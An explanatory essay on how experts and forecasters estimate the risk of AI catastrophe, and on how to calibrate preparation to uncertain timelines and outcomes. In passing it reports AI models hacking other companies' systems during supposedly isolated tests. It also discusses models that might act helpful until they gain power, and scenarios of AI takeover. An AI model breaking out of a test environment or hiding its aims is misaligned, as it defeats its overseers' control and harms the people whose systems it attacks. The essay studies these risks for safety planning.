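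The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters' short-range accuracy was unrelated to their long-term estimates, so it doesn't show whether to trust the superforecasters or the experts. But only a handful of the 38 resolved questions concerned AI, so the study could easily have missed a modest link between skill at forecasting AI and views about its risks. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

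Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. General pessimism could explain this pattern, but it could also arise if some participants had good reasons to think civilisation is fragile. The pattern therefore can't show which group is biased.

The wording of a question may affect forecasts more than the forecaster's temperament does. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude, enough to turn 1% into 1 in 100 million. One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible,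 but an effect a thousand times smaller would still turn 3% into 0.003%.

In its 2026 surveys, LEAP asked about AI's benefits as well as its harms. In April and May, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. These figures are shares of respondents, not estimates of the probability of a good outcome.

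The next survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about an AI-related catastrophe on the tournament's definition. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An outcome forecast therefore has to change when a speed forecast does. Suppose that someone accepts the last column and, for simplicity, considers only these two scenarios. If they give rapid progress a 30% chance, their risk by 2100 is

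0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 2% = 4.4%.

If METR's report persuades them that rapid progress is 60% likely, their estimate of the risk rises to 6.8%, even though they have learned nothing new about whether AI is safe.

A person can consistently think that AI will probably be good for the country and that it has a 10% chance of killing hundreds of millions of people. The same survey asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. So the public thinks such a disaster is less likely than the specialists do but is also less confident of a benefit, and neither "optimistic" nor "pessimistic" describes that combination well.

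### What people mean by p(doom)

AI researchers often give a single figure called p(doom), their estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains, some of them mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Few people outside the field had heard of the term before September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed with much of it. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, quotes Hubinger's estimate in full. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several older ones, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss'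 on Survival by 2030*, reports one from Thanksgiving. The table shows how much the events differ:

| Person | Event | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | More than 10% |
| Nikola Jurkovic, METR | Humanity is destroyed or disempowered, if nobody deliberately slows AI down | Before the end of 2030 | About 50% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | AI causes human extinction | None given | 10–20% |
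| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |

If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, and a 50% chance by the end of 2030 is about 16% a year. The gap is partly real disagreement. It also exists because the forecasts cover different events (people can lose power without dying) and because Jurkovic's forecast assumes that nobody slows AI down. That condition is easily left out, as in the Deccan Chronicle headline *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026).

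A striking phrase can also make an estimate sound higher than it is. Nate Soares told The Spectator that a person born today probably has a better chance of dying by AI than of graduating from high school. That sounds like near-certain doom. But about 87% of American students graduate on time, and a child whom AI kills first won't. If the chance of that is d, the statement is true when

d > 0.87 × (1 − d),

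which means any d above about 47%. Soares may well believe a much higher figure, but this remark doesn't require one.

The same estimate can also seem hopeful or alarming. In 2019, AI Impacts interviewed researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI safety. One of them, Rohin Shah, estimated a 90% chance that AI would be safe without extra intervention. That leaves a 10% chance that it wouldn't be, which is close to the figure that alarmed millions of people when Hubinger gave it seven years later.

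Some forecasters have become less worried. David Dalrymple, who ran a British government research programme on safe AI, has lowered his p(doom) to 5%, according to the title of *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview. At the extremes, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, though he calls any estimate a wild guess. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is reporting a gut feeling.

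### Optimism bias and its critics

If these estimates are largely gut feelings, they may share the biases of gut feelings. The best-known evidence of a bias towards optimism comes from the psychologist Neil Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), which asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates' chances. On average, students thought they were more likely than their classmates to have good experiences, such as owning a home, and less likely to have bad ones, such as a heart attack before the age of 40. The average student's chances can't be better than average, so some students must have been too optimistic. They were more optimistic about avoiding bad events that they thought people could control.

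Weinstein then tested whether people are optimistic because they think of the things in their own favour and forget that others have advantages too. Some students listed what affected their chances. Others read those lists before making their own estimates, which reduced their optimism but did not eliminate it.

Later researchers asked why the bias persists even when people learn the facts. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011), Tali Sharot and colleagues had people estimate their chances of suffering 80 unpleasant events, including robbery and Alzheimer's disease. Participants then saw how common each event was among people like them and gave a second estimate. They changed their estimates more when the news was better than expected than when it was worse.

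The psychologists Adam Harris, Ulrike Hahn and Punit Shah argue that much of this evidence is a statistical artefact. In 2011 Harris and Hahn showed that unbiased people can seem optimistic on the usual questionnaires. Suppose 5 people in 100 will get a disease, and everyone knows whether they will. On a scale from −3 ("much less likely than average") to +3 ("much more likely"), 95 people correctly answer −3 and five correctly answer +3. The average is −2.7, which looks like strong optimism even though every answer is right. For a rare good event, such as winning a large prize, the same arithmetic makes unbiased people look pessimistic.

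Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) made a similar objection to Sharot's experiment in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*. Suppose a woman thinks the average person has a 40% chance of some illness, but puts her own chance at 25% because her healthy family history halves her odds. She then learns that the average is only 30%. This is good news, and halving the new average odds should lower her estimate to about 18%. But 30% is higher than her original 25%, so the experimenter records it as bad news and concludes that she refused to accept it.

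Sharot's group replied that the asymmetry remains when researchers also ask what people believed about the average. The critics later found a similar asymmetry for neutral events, which is hard to explain by wishful thinking. Some people are probably too hopeful about some parts of their own lives, but it is much less clear that wishful thinking is a general feature of how people form beliefs.

Even if Weinstein and Sharot are entirely right, their results don't transfer easily to forecasts of AI catastrophe. Their participants compared themselves with other people or learned an established rate. A catastrophe that kills everyone has no established rate, and nobody would fare better than anyone else. Optimism about one's own life also doesn't imply optimism about the world, since people commonly expect their own lives to go better than their country.

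The studies apply more directly to how AI companies see themselves. In explaining his resignation, Coxon said that Anthropic keeps racing towards superintelligence because it fears that others would build it less responsibly. If the leaders of every company believe that their own is more careful than average, at least one of them is wrong, and Weinstein's finding about control suggests that people in charge of a project are especially prone to this mistake. But by Harris and Hahn's arithmetic, most of them could still be right. If four companies are careful and a fifth is reckless, the four are all safer than average.

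### Negativity bias and failed predictions of doom

People also give bad news more attention than equally strong good news, which psychologists call negativity bias. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Claire Robertson and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 105,000 headline versions that the website Upworthy had shown to readers at random. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word increased the share of readers who clicked by 2.3%.

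This can distort which forecasts people hear without making any of them wrong. Coxon's resignation post had more than 110 million views within days. Few people will have seen Hubinger's view that today's AI models pose a low risk. People who judge expert opinion by social media will therefore probably think experts are more worried than they are. The Upworthy study measured clicks, though, so it provides no evidence that the experts themselves exaggerate.

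Failed predictions of doom are a reason to suspect that forecasts of AI catastrophe might be too pessimistic. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines that decade killed a few million. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said nuclear explosions were certain within ten years unless countries restricted their weapons. Countries signed some treaties but also built thousands more warheads, and none used one in war.

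These failures show that intelligent people can be far too sure of disaster, often because they underestimate how others will respond. Farmers planted better varieties of wheat and rice, for example. Snow was wrong to call a war certain. If he had given it a 30% chance, the peaceful decade that followed would hardly count against him. Jurkovic avoids part of the problem by making his forecast conditional on no slowdown, but other responses, such as a breakthrough in alignment after a frightening accident, could still prevent the outcome.

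Lists of failed predictions also leave out the warnings that came true. Epidemiologists had warned for years of a pandemic like Covid-19, and some economists saw the 2008 financial crisis coming. Past predictions of human extinction had to be wrong for anyone to be here to record their failure. Philosophers disagree about how much we can infer about past dangers from our survival, but a record of failed predictions is weaker evidence against new warnings than it seems.

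### Yudkowsky and Soares on the builders

Yudkowsky and Soares think the people building AI assume alignment is as easy as they need it to be. In their book, they compare the field to alchemy, whose practitioners were hopeful because they knew too little to see how hard their task was. They argue that researchers will probably succeed at some point in building AI far smarter than any human. They think alignment is hard because current methods give people very little control over what such an AI will aim for, and most of the vast number of things it could aim for leave no room for humans.

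Yudkowsky and Soares think a good outcome from superintelligence is too specific to happen unless something is steering towards it, and that the hopeful stories people tell about it are wishful thinking. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they illustrate this with a prediction that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Anyone could invent hundreds of stories that end this way, but that is no reason to give the prediction a middling probability.

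There is some evidence for their complaint about the builders. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. But someone who publicly gives extinction more than a 10% chance is hardly assuming that the problem is easy. If Coxon is right about the company's motives, its staff may be going ahead because they expect a rival to do worse. That forecast about competition could also be wrong. The complaint applies much more to people who are confident that alignment will be simple than to people who are frightened and continue anyway.

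The whale argument is also incomplete, because the number of possible outcomes doesn't determine their probabilities. There are far more ways to arrange bricks as rubble than as a house, but a builder usually produces a house. The argument works only if AI training doesn't reliably produce what its developers intend, which is the point in dispute.

### Belrose and Pope on the worried

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argue that training is an effective way to shape an AI's behaviour because it adjusts the whole system towards what developers reward, while parents and teachers can only influence a child from outside. Developers can also inspect and change every number inside an AI model, run it thousands of times in invented situations and reset it after a mistake, none of which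 is possible with a human.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope respond to arguments like the one about whales. There are vastly more ways for a neural network to fit its training examples and fail on new ones than to succeed on both. Someone who only counted possibilities would therefore predict that neural networks are useless. But they work very well, so training must heavily favour some solutions over others. Belrose and Pope conclude that existing systems have not borne out theories of AI doom from before the era of language models.

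Optimists also suspect that worried experts are self-selected, since people who fear AI are the most likely to make a career of studying its dangers. The tournament provides some support for this. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat, compared with 9% of superforecasters. One reader of the institute's announcement added that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. But selection also affects the less worried groups. People who expect AI to cause human extinction rarely take jobs selling it, and superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy on questions where the world usually changed little.

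Success on new examples is good evidence that training can produce the right behaviour, but weaker evidence about the aims behind it. A model whose aim is to help people and a model whose aim is to look helpful until it has more power would behave identically in most tests. Belrose and Pope could reply that the second kind of model is needlessly complicated and training would seldom produce it. Pessimists think that training a model on long projects, in which gaining resources and avoiding interruption help it to succeed, could push it towards the second aim.

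Recent events lend some support to both pessimistic and optimistic forecasts. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test in a supposedly isolated environment. Anthropic and Meta later reported hacks by their own systems. Developers evidently cannot easily control models in every sense, even when they can inspect them completely. However, breaking into a computer to complete a task does not show that an agent seeks power for its own sake, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems are not capable of making humanity lose control.

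The 2019 interviews suggest that it is more useful to compare what the two sides expect institutions to do about safety problems. The main reason for optimism was that AI would improve gradually and researchers would fix problems as they appeared. Several of the optimists' reasons weren't technical. For instance, they expected researchers to stop and repair a faulty system instead of patching it and releasing it again. Shah said a sudden jump to vastly more capable AI would make him pretty worried, and both he and Christiano said that seeing how institutions handle safety problems could change their minds. Outsiders can find out whether companies repair the causes of such hacks long before they can find out what goals a superintelligence would have.

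Christiano was one of the optimists in those interviews. By 2026 he was warning of a rapid cycle in which AI improves itself, and wrote that he expected humanity to lose control permanently if anyone built superintelligence without more robust alignment. Much of the optimism in 2019 had relied on the assumption that progress would be gradual, which no longer looked safe.

### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

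In their 2024 essay on existential risk probabilities, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore both sides' numbers. They consider three ways to justify a probability. It can rest on past cases, as when insurers estimate the risk of a car crash, but there are no past cases of superintelligence. It can follow from a well-tested theory, but nobody has one for AI. Or it can rest on a forecaster's judgement, but nobody can measure whether a person's estimates of very rare disasters are accurate. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that one group's guesses don't qualify.

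Their objection works well against false precision. Nobody can justify saying 3% rather than 2%, and the public's answers about extinction suggest that rewording a question may change people's estimates more than years of argument would. But their calculation that it could take a trillion forecasts to tell two forecasters apart concerns tiny probabilities. If one person says 10% and another says 50% on the same questions, and 10% is correct, a dozen independent questions are enough for the Brier score to rank them correctly more than 95% of the time. We can't test forecasts of AI takeover on a dozen independent cases, but we can still partly check those that give a large probability by an early date.

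Jurkovic's forecast is an example. Suppose that a reader can't decide between his 50% and a forecaster who says 1%. If 2031 arrives with humans still in charge and nobody has slowed AI down, the reader's confidence in the 50% forecast should fall from one half to

(0.5 × 0.50) / (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.34.

That is worth knowing but far from decisive. Hinton's 10–20%, with no date attached, can't even be tested this much.

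Avoiding probabilities is also hard. A government that does nothing because the estimates are unreliable is acting as if the risk were low, and one that bans AI is acting as if it were high. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that some policies make sense across a wide range of risks, so officials don't have to choose a number. How much such policies can achieve matters for preparation, but it doesn't make one forecast better than another.

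### Olah's scale of difficulty

In June 2023, Anthropic researcher Chris Olah published a graph that offers an alternative to a single p(doom). It shows how difficult alignment might be, on a scale from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo project" and "P vs NP" (a famous unsolved problem in computer science) to "impossible". As Häggström describes it, the graph is meant to convey that nobody knows the true level, so people should spread their belief over the scale as a probability distribution. It is also meant to convey that narrowing this distribution is very important, because each level calls for a different kind of work.

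In this invented example, the forecaster gives each level a weight and then estimates the chance of catastrophe at that level, assuming that companies build superintelligence with about as much safety work as they do now. The fourth column gives the forecaster's estimate of how likely today's models would be to behave as well as they do if alignment were that hard.

| Difficulty of alignment | Weight | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of today's good behaviour | Weight after taking it into account |
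|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 20% | 1% | 90% | 25% |
| Steam engine | 35% | 5% | 80% | 39% |
| Apollo project | 25% | 30% | 60% | 21% |
| P vs NP | 15% | 80% | 50% | 11% |
| Impossible | 5% | 100% | 50% | 4% |

Before considering how today's models behave, the overall risk is

0.20 × 1% + 0.35 × 5% + 0.25 × 30% + 0.15 × 80% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 26%.

Nearly two-thirds of the risk comes from the two hardest levels, although they have only a fifth of the weight. To get the last column, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the number in the fourth column and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The risk then falls to about 21%.

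Belrose and Pope disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about the fourth column. Someone who thinks that weak models would behave well however hard alignment is should put the same number in every row, which leaves the risk at 26%. Someone who thinks that a very hard alignment problem would already have produced obviously dangerous models might put 5% in the last two rows, which reduces the risk to 11%. They can argue about what behavior to expect from today's models if alignment is as hard as P versus NP, without calling each other pessimists or optimists.

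A distribution also contains information that a single number leaves out. Another forecaster, using the same chances of catastrophe, might put 74% on "trivial" and 26% on "impossible", for an overall risk of 27%, almost the same as the first forecaster's original figure. But more safety research could help a great deal if the problem's difficulty is at the "Apollo project" level, while someone who thinks the problem is either trivial or impossible would expect it to help very little.

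Häggström once wondered whether Yudkowsky should be less open about his despair, since it could demoralise alignment researchers. Olah's graph changed his mind, and although he finds Yudkowsky overconfident, he came to think that if someone with decades of experience believes the problem is extremely hard, others need to hear it so that they can adjust how much weight they give that possibility.

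The labels may also become outdated, because they measure difficulty by human effort. AI solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics in 2026, and it might take a year to solve an alignment problem that would take people a century. But mathematicians can check a proof, whereas nobody yet has a comparable way to check that a superintelligence's aims are good, so AI's help might not make the hardest levels any safer.

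Olah's scale covers only the technical problem. Even if that problem is easy, people could fail to solve it by rushing, so the forecaster has to allow for this in the "chance of catastrophe" column. The risk of rushing depends on whether companies and governments can agree to hold back, and Häggström argues that a forecast about this can help bring about the outcome it predicts. A company that is sure its rivals will never slow down has less reason to slow down itself, so an agreement can fail simply because everyone expects it to. Expecting alignment to be hard, by contrast, doesn't make it much harder.

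## Deciding how much to prepare

People who disagree about whether advanced AI will turn out well can still agree on how much to prepare for it. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to sitting on an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say won't. It would be foolish to do nothing just because the experts disagree.

Calibrated preparedness means matching preparation to the full range of plausible dates and outcomes, the harm at stake and the time the preparation takes. Planners need to estimate how likely the bad outcomes are, but they don't need to decide whether things will go well, because a precaution can be worth taking even if the harm it guards against will probably never happen.

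The forecast should be unbiased, but the plan can guard more against one kind of mistake if that kind would do more harm. Someone who expects the drive to an airport to take 40 minutes may set off 90 minutes before check-in closes. They still expect a 40-minute drive, but missing a flight is much worse than waiting in a terminal.

A safety margin belongs in the preparations rather than in the forecast. If a forecaster reports 8% when the evidence supports 4%, a planner may add a second margin without knowing that the figure already includes one. Other people who use the forecast may need to err in the opposite direction. A hospital that depends on AI software and an investor deciding whether to sell shares in AI companies lose different things when they are wrong, so both are better off starting from 4%.

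### When a measure is worth its cost

Suppose that a safety measure costs 2, the harm it guards against would cost 100, and the measure removes 30% of that harm. If the harm has probability p, the measure is worth its cost when

p × 0.30 × 100 > 2,

which means any p above 2/30, or about 6.7%.

| Chance of the harm | Average harm avoided | Worth a cost of 2? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | No |
| 6% | 1.8 | No, but only just |
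| 20% | 6 | Yes, three times over |

At 6%, the decision depends on numbers that nobody knows precisely. If the measure removed 35% of the harm instead of 30%, the threshold would fall to 5.7% and the measure would be worth taking. At 1% or 20%, even fairly large errors in the other numbers wouldn't change the decision.

Changing the forecast of how fast AI will progress can also change the decision. In the example built on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP forecasts, raising the chance of rapid AI progress from 30% to 60% increased the risk of catastrophe by 2100 from 4.4% to 6.8%, just enough to make the measure worth taking.

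The same rule shows when to stop adding measures. Suppose that several are available, each costing 2 and removing 30% of whatever harm the earlier ones leave. The first reduces the harm from 100 to 70, so the second is worth buying only if the chance of harm is above 9.5%. The threshold rises to 13.6% for the third, 19.4% for the fourth and 27.8% for the fifth. A person who puts the chance of harm at 10% should therefore buy two measures, and a person who puts it at 20% should buy four. Although one estimate is twice the other, they agree on the first two measures and need to argue only about the third and fourth.

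### Which date to prepare for

Being ready too early costs something too, since staff need salaries and equipment goes out of date. Suppose that each year of being unready after AGI arrives costs three times as much as each year of being ready before it arrives. Let F be the chance that AGI arrives before the planned date. Moving that date back by a year saves 1 if AGI hasn't arrived, and costs 3 if it has. The two balance when

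1 × (1 − F) = 3 × F,

so F is 25%. The best date to plan for is therefore the 25th percentile of the forecast, the date by which AGI has a one in four chance of having arrived.

The 25% point of LEAP's distribution is 2039, compared with a median of 2050. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the 25% point moves to about 2042, if the probability rises steadily between the dates the experts gave.

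The right date depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If preparing too early and preparing too late are equally harmful, the planner should use the median. If preparing too late is nine times as harmful, the planner should use the 10th percentile. If preparing too early is three times as harmful, the right date is the 75th percentile, which for LEAP is 2065. Preparing too early can be the more harmful mistake when it involves detailed regulations. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of a 1992 US law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress had passed it.

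The rule also assumes that harm builds up year by year. If an unprepared country would instead suffer all the harm on the day AGI arrives, it should be ready as soon as the chance of arrival in the coming year, multiplied by the harm, exceeds that year's cost of staying ready. With a harm of 100 and an annual cost of 2, the threshold is a 2% chance of arrival within the year.

AGI is often the wrong event to plan for, because AI can do serious damage before it can do every office job. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. If that happens, they gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would be by 2035. The overall chance of such an event therefore reaches 25% in about 2033, some nine years before the chance of AGI does. Forecasters most often expected the damage to come from cyberattacks or from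 errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, so a power company should plan for the earlier date.

### Starting in time

A measure that takes four years must start four years before the date on which it has to be ready.

| Forecast | 25% chance by | Start a four-year measure by |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, AGI if it arrives before 2100 | 2039 | 2035 |
| LEAP experts, AGI without that condition | About 2042 | About 2038 |
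| LEAP experts, AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | About 2033 | About 2029 |
| Metaculus, AGI (February 2026) | 2029 | 2025 |

The choice of forecast matters at least as much here as the choice of percentile. On Metaculus's forecast, anyone who hasn't begun is already late. The measure could still be useful, because work started at the end of 2026 would finish at the end of 2030, and the forecast implies roughly a two in three chance that AGI won't have arrived by then. However, a quicker, less thorough version might now be the better choice.

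In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and that transformative AI (AI powerful enough to take over the world or to double the rate of scientific progress) has about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. The book would therefore keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord used to think there was no time to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

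Ord argues more broadly that planning for any single date, even a well-chosen one, is a mistake. He splits Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by US presidential term, which gives a 28% chance that it arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but a plan that works only then will probably fail. If such AI arrives in 2028, today's president and AI companies will probably still be in charge. By 2035, China may lead in chips and some of those companies may have gone bankrupt.

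The 25th percentile is useful for timing one measure, such as an emergency plan for a power grid, but a government or a large funder should spread its efforts between work that should help within two years and work, such as founding a research field, that will help only if AI takes a decade or more. Ord thinks the world as a whole does too little to prepare for AI arriving early, while people who already work on AI risk may do too little that would help if it arrives late. He admits he doesn't know exactly what these people are working on.

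In his view, officials who hear that the date is uncertain often make one of two mistakes. They choose whichever date suits them, because the evidence doesn't rule it out, or they wait for the uncertainty to resolve. It probably won't resolve until the events have begun, when only the crudest responses will be possible.

### Is too much optimism worse than too much pessimism?

The three-to-one ratio above was an assumption. Häggström asks more generally whether excessive optimism about AI does more harm than excessive pessimism. Too much optimism may lead people to press ahead recklessly with unsafe technology, while the extra caution from too much pessimism is "less obviously catastrophic". But pessimism may also persuade researchers and the public that they can do nothing.

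He doesn't settle the question, but he thinks undue pessimism about whether people can agree to hold back is much more lethal than undue pessimism about alignment, because it can be self-fulfilling. Researchers who have little hope of solving alignment may still work on it because it is one of the most interesting questions there are.

The strongest argument for leaning towards caution is that some mistakes are permanent. A government that delays a safe AI system by a year can release it the next year, but if a company releases a system that takes control from humans, nobody can undo the mistake. A planner who is unsure whether a system is safe should therefore treat releasing a dangerous system as a worse mistake than delaying a safe one, and sometimes a much worse one.

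One reply is that caution also leads to deaths. According to LEAP's forecasts, about 1.15 million fewer people would die of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. Ending a delay can't reverse the deaths that occurred during it. Delays may also last longer than intended because, as Winter and Bullock point out, regulations are hard to change once they are in place. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from avoidable air pollution.

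The threshold rule can account for this if the planner counts lost benefits as part of the cost. Suppose the measure costing 2 also delays benefits worth 5. Its full cost is then 7, and it is worth taking only if the risk is above 7/30, or about 23%, so even the person who puts the risk at 20% should reject it. The threshold for a testing laboratory that delays nothing stays at 6.7%. The argument for caution is much stronger for some measures than for others, and someone can consistently support the laboratory and oppose a pause.

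False alarms also make people less willing to listen to the next warning. Ord expects this to happen in 2027, because many people heard *AI 2027* described as a firm prediction. A warning that expresses uncertainty, such as "a one in four chance by 2029", is less likely to discredit the person who gave it.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

The threshold rule fails if there is no limit on how large the harm can be. With a harm of 100 million instead of 100, the measure in the example is worth taking at any probability above one in 15 million. Nobody can tell a risk of one in 15 million from a risk of one in 15 billion, so the rule would justify almost any measure that someone claimed might prevent extinction, and could justify two measures that contradict each other.

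Some scholars accept a version of this reasoning and argue that even a very low probability of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that AI's benefits may be as unlimited as its risks, since it could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If both the possible loss and the possible benefit are infinite, the calculation gives no answer. Winter and Bullock also doubt that restrictions in democracies would make catastrophe less likely in the long run, because research would continue in authoritarian states.

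This is a good reason to reject arguments that depend on one-in-a-million risks, but most estimates of the risk from AI are not that small. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2.1%. At that probability, a measure that removes 30% of the harm is worth its cost if the harm would be at least about 160 times that cost. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, many measures would meet that test without assuming infinite stakes. It is still worth checking whether a measure would meet it if the probability were ten times lower, because if it wouldn't, the decision depends on a number that informed people dispute.

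### Measures that pay in many futures

Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. They prefer resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage from many kinds of failure. The Centre for Future Generations, which has written five scenarios for advanced AI, also calls for resilience in cybersecurity, the economy, public institutions and the information people rely on.

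This understandably appeals to people who can't agree on p(doom). Suppose a serious AI-related accident would do $20 billion of damage, and spending $500 million on backup systems would prevent a tenth of that damage. The spending is worthwhile if the accident has more than a 25% chance of happening. Even the public, the least worried of LEAP's three groups, put the chance of a major harmful event by 2050 above 25%, so all three groups could support it. Protection against cybercrime is a similar case, because the median expert expects the losses that victims report to the FBI to rise from $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and to $70 billion if it is rapid.

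Resilience protects much less against the worst outcomes. Backup generators would help a city through a cyberattack but would hardly slow down a superintelligence trying to take over. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 20% can support all of these measures and still think most of the danger remains.

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy AI regulation for now, but to build the ability to regulate later by hiring experts, setting up secure testing and giving agencies flexible legal powers. Their argument depends on there being a real chance of transformative AI within ten years, and on institutions taking years to build. It doesn't depend on a particular date or on whether AI will turn out well, but it assumes that governments will recognise the danger in time to use their new powers.

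However, they go too far in arguing that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on such measures because even a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify the cost. Like the argument from infinite harm, this reasoning would justify far too much. Money is also limited, so a programme with a 5% chance of helping has to compete with others that may have a 50% chance.

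### Drexler's search for options

In AI Prospects' *AI Options, not 'Optimism'*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that estimating the odds is a job for spectators. People who can affect the outcome should imagine success, work backwards to what it requires, and look for ways to achieve it. Drexler assumes that developers will be able to steer superintelligence, because he thinks nothing else will matter if they can't. On that assumption, people in any future worth planning for will have very powerful AI to help with their other problems.

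Software security is one of his examples. A superintelligence could exploit any flaw in a program, so reliable security more or less requires a mathematical proof that the software behaves as intended. Writing such proofs for all important software is far too much work for people, but AI could do it. A planner who assumed only today's tools would dismiss the idea as unrealistic.

Drexler is right that the odds sometimes don't matter. Suppose one project would be worth 50 and another 30 if superintelligence is steerable, and both would be worth nothing otherwise. The first has the higher expected value whether the chance of steerability is 90% (45 versus 27) or 30% (15 versus 9).

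But the odds matter when the options are useful in different kinds of future. Suppose that delaying superintelligence is worth 40 if it would otherwise be uncontrollable and nothing if it would be steerable. If the chance that it would be steerable is 90%, delay is worth 4 and the first project is much better. If the chance is 30%, delay is worth 28 and is much better than the first project. Drexler's method is good for finding projects that people have overlooked, but it can't show whether to build superintelligence now or wait. It doesn't need a date for AGI, but it does need a forecast of the order in which abilities will arrive, because AI-written proofs will be of little use if AI-run attacks come several years earlier.

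### Commitments triggered by measured abilities

A company or government can instead decide in advance what it will do when AI reaches a certain level of ability. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can break into well-defended networks until it has safeguards that outside testers can't get around. In a blueprint for US federal rules, OpenAI asks for public institutions that can evaluate the most advanced AI, track changes in its abilities and help governments judge whether more safeguards are needed.

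Commitments like these tie a company's preparations to test results, so it does little if progress is slow and acts early if progress is fast. They still depend on a forecast, because safeguards take time to build. The trigger has to come well before the danger, and how far before depends on how fast AI is expected to progress.

Suppose that AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 80 hours, and that safeguards take a year to build. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in that year, so work on the safeguards has to start when the horizon reaches 10 hours. If it doubles every seven months, it grows about 3.3-fold, and work can wait until 24 hours. A company that assumes the slower rate and gets the faster one will have a dangerous model about five months before its safeguards are ready. It may also fail to notice when the horizon reaches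 24 hours, because that is beyond the range that METR could measure reliably in May 2026.

Without agreed triggers, governments have to improvise. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after their release. LEAP's experts had just given a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's first public release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Relying on governments to act at the right moment would therefore be risky. Relying on companies also has risks, since Anthropic has already overhauled its own policy of this kind, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

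### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040* in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises the steps. In 2029 the two countries declare where their AI chips are, inspect each other's data centres and pause the training of new models. From 2030 companies resume research, but almost all of it is public, so that outsiders can check its safety and rivals can catch up. In 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, they stop making it more capable and use it to work on alignment. They resume work towards superintelligence in 2040 if they are confident that it is safe.

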